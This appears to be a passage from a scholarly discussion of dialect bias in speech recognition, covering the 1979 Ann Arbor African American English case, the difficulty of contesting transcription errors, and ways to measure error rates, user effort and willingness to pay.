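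Mengesha and colleagues describe a 1979 lawsuit on behalf of eleven African American children in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Schools had wrongly placed them in special education because teachers and standardised tests failed to capture their command of English. The court found that the school district had broken federal law by failing to recognise African American English, and ordered it to adapt its teaching. Although the case concerned human listeners, it is an example of stronger evidence because the families could point to a decision about particular children and to the misunderstanding behind it.

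To contest the decision, a job applicant whose speech was transcribed wrongly would need the recording, the automatic transcript and the record of the decision, and would have to show that an accurate transcript could have changed the outcome. The employer usually holds all three, so the applicant may never learn of the error. A lack of complaints would therefore be poor evidence that errors cause no harm.

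### What the system is worth to each group

Neither Mengesha and colleagues nor Liang and Wassink ran a recogniser on their participants' speech to measure error rates, so their results can't show whether people who feel excluded get more errors than others, or how much frustration a given WER causes. Researchers could find out by measuring each participant's WER and asking about effort and feelings in the same session. They would also need mainstream speakers for comparison, and people who have stopped using the technology, because a survey of regular users misses those the system has served worst.

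Diaries and surveys also depend on what people notice and consider normal. Someone who has spoken slowly to their phone for ten years may no longer think of it as effort, while someone who joined a study about bias may be looking for it. Timing people as they complete a task avoids both problems but does not measure embarrassment. In an experiment, researchers can give two groups exactly the same errors and compare the effects, as long as the task is close enough to real use.

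Feelings and time are hard to combine in one measure, so economists often ask what people would pay for an improvement. Liang and Wassink asked this about a service that recognised diverse dialects better. Of the 207 people who answered, 63% said they would pay something. About a quarter preferred a single payment, and 22% would pay $10 a month or more. These answers are an imperfect measure of utility because richer people can offer more and people often promise more than they would spend. Also, the only way to refuse was to choose "Not willing to pay—I feel I should be compensated", so a person with no interest in voice recognition had to give the same answer as one who wanted it badly but thought it unfair to pay extra for a service that already worked for others.
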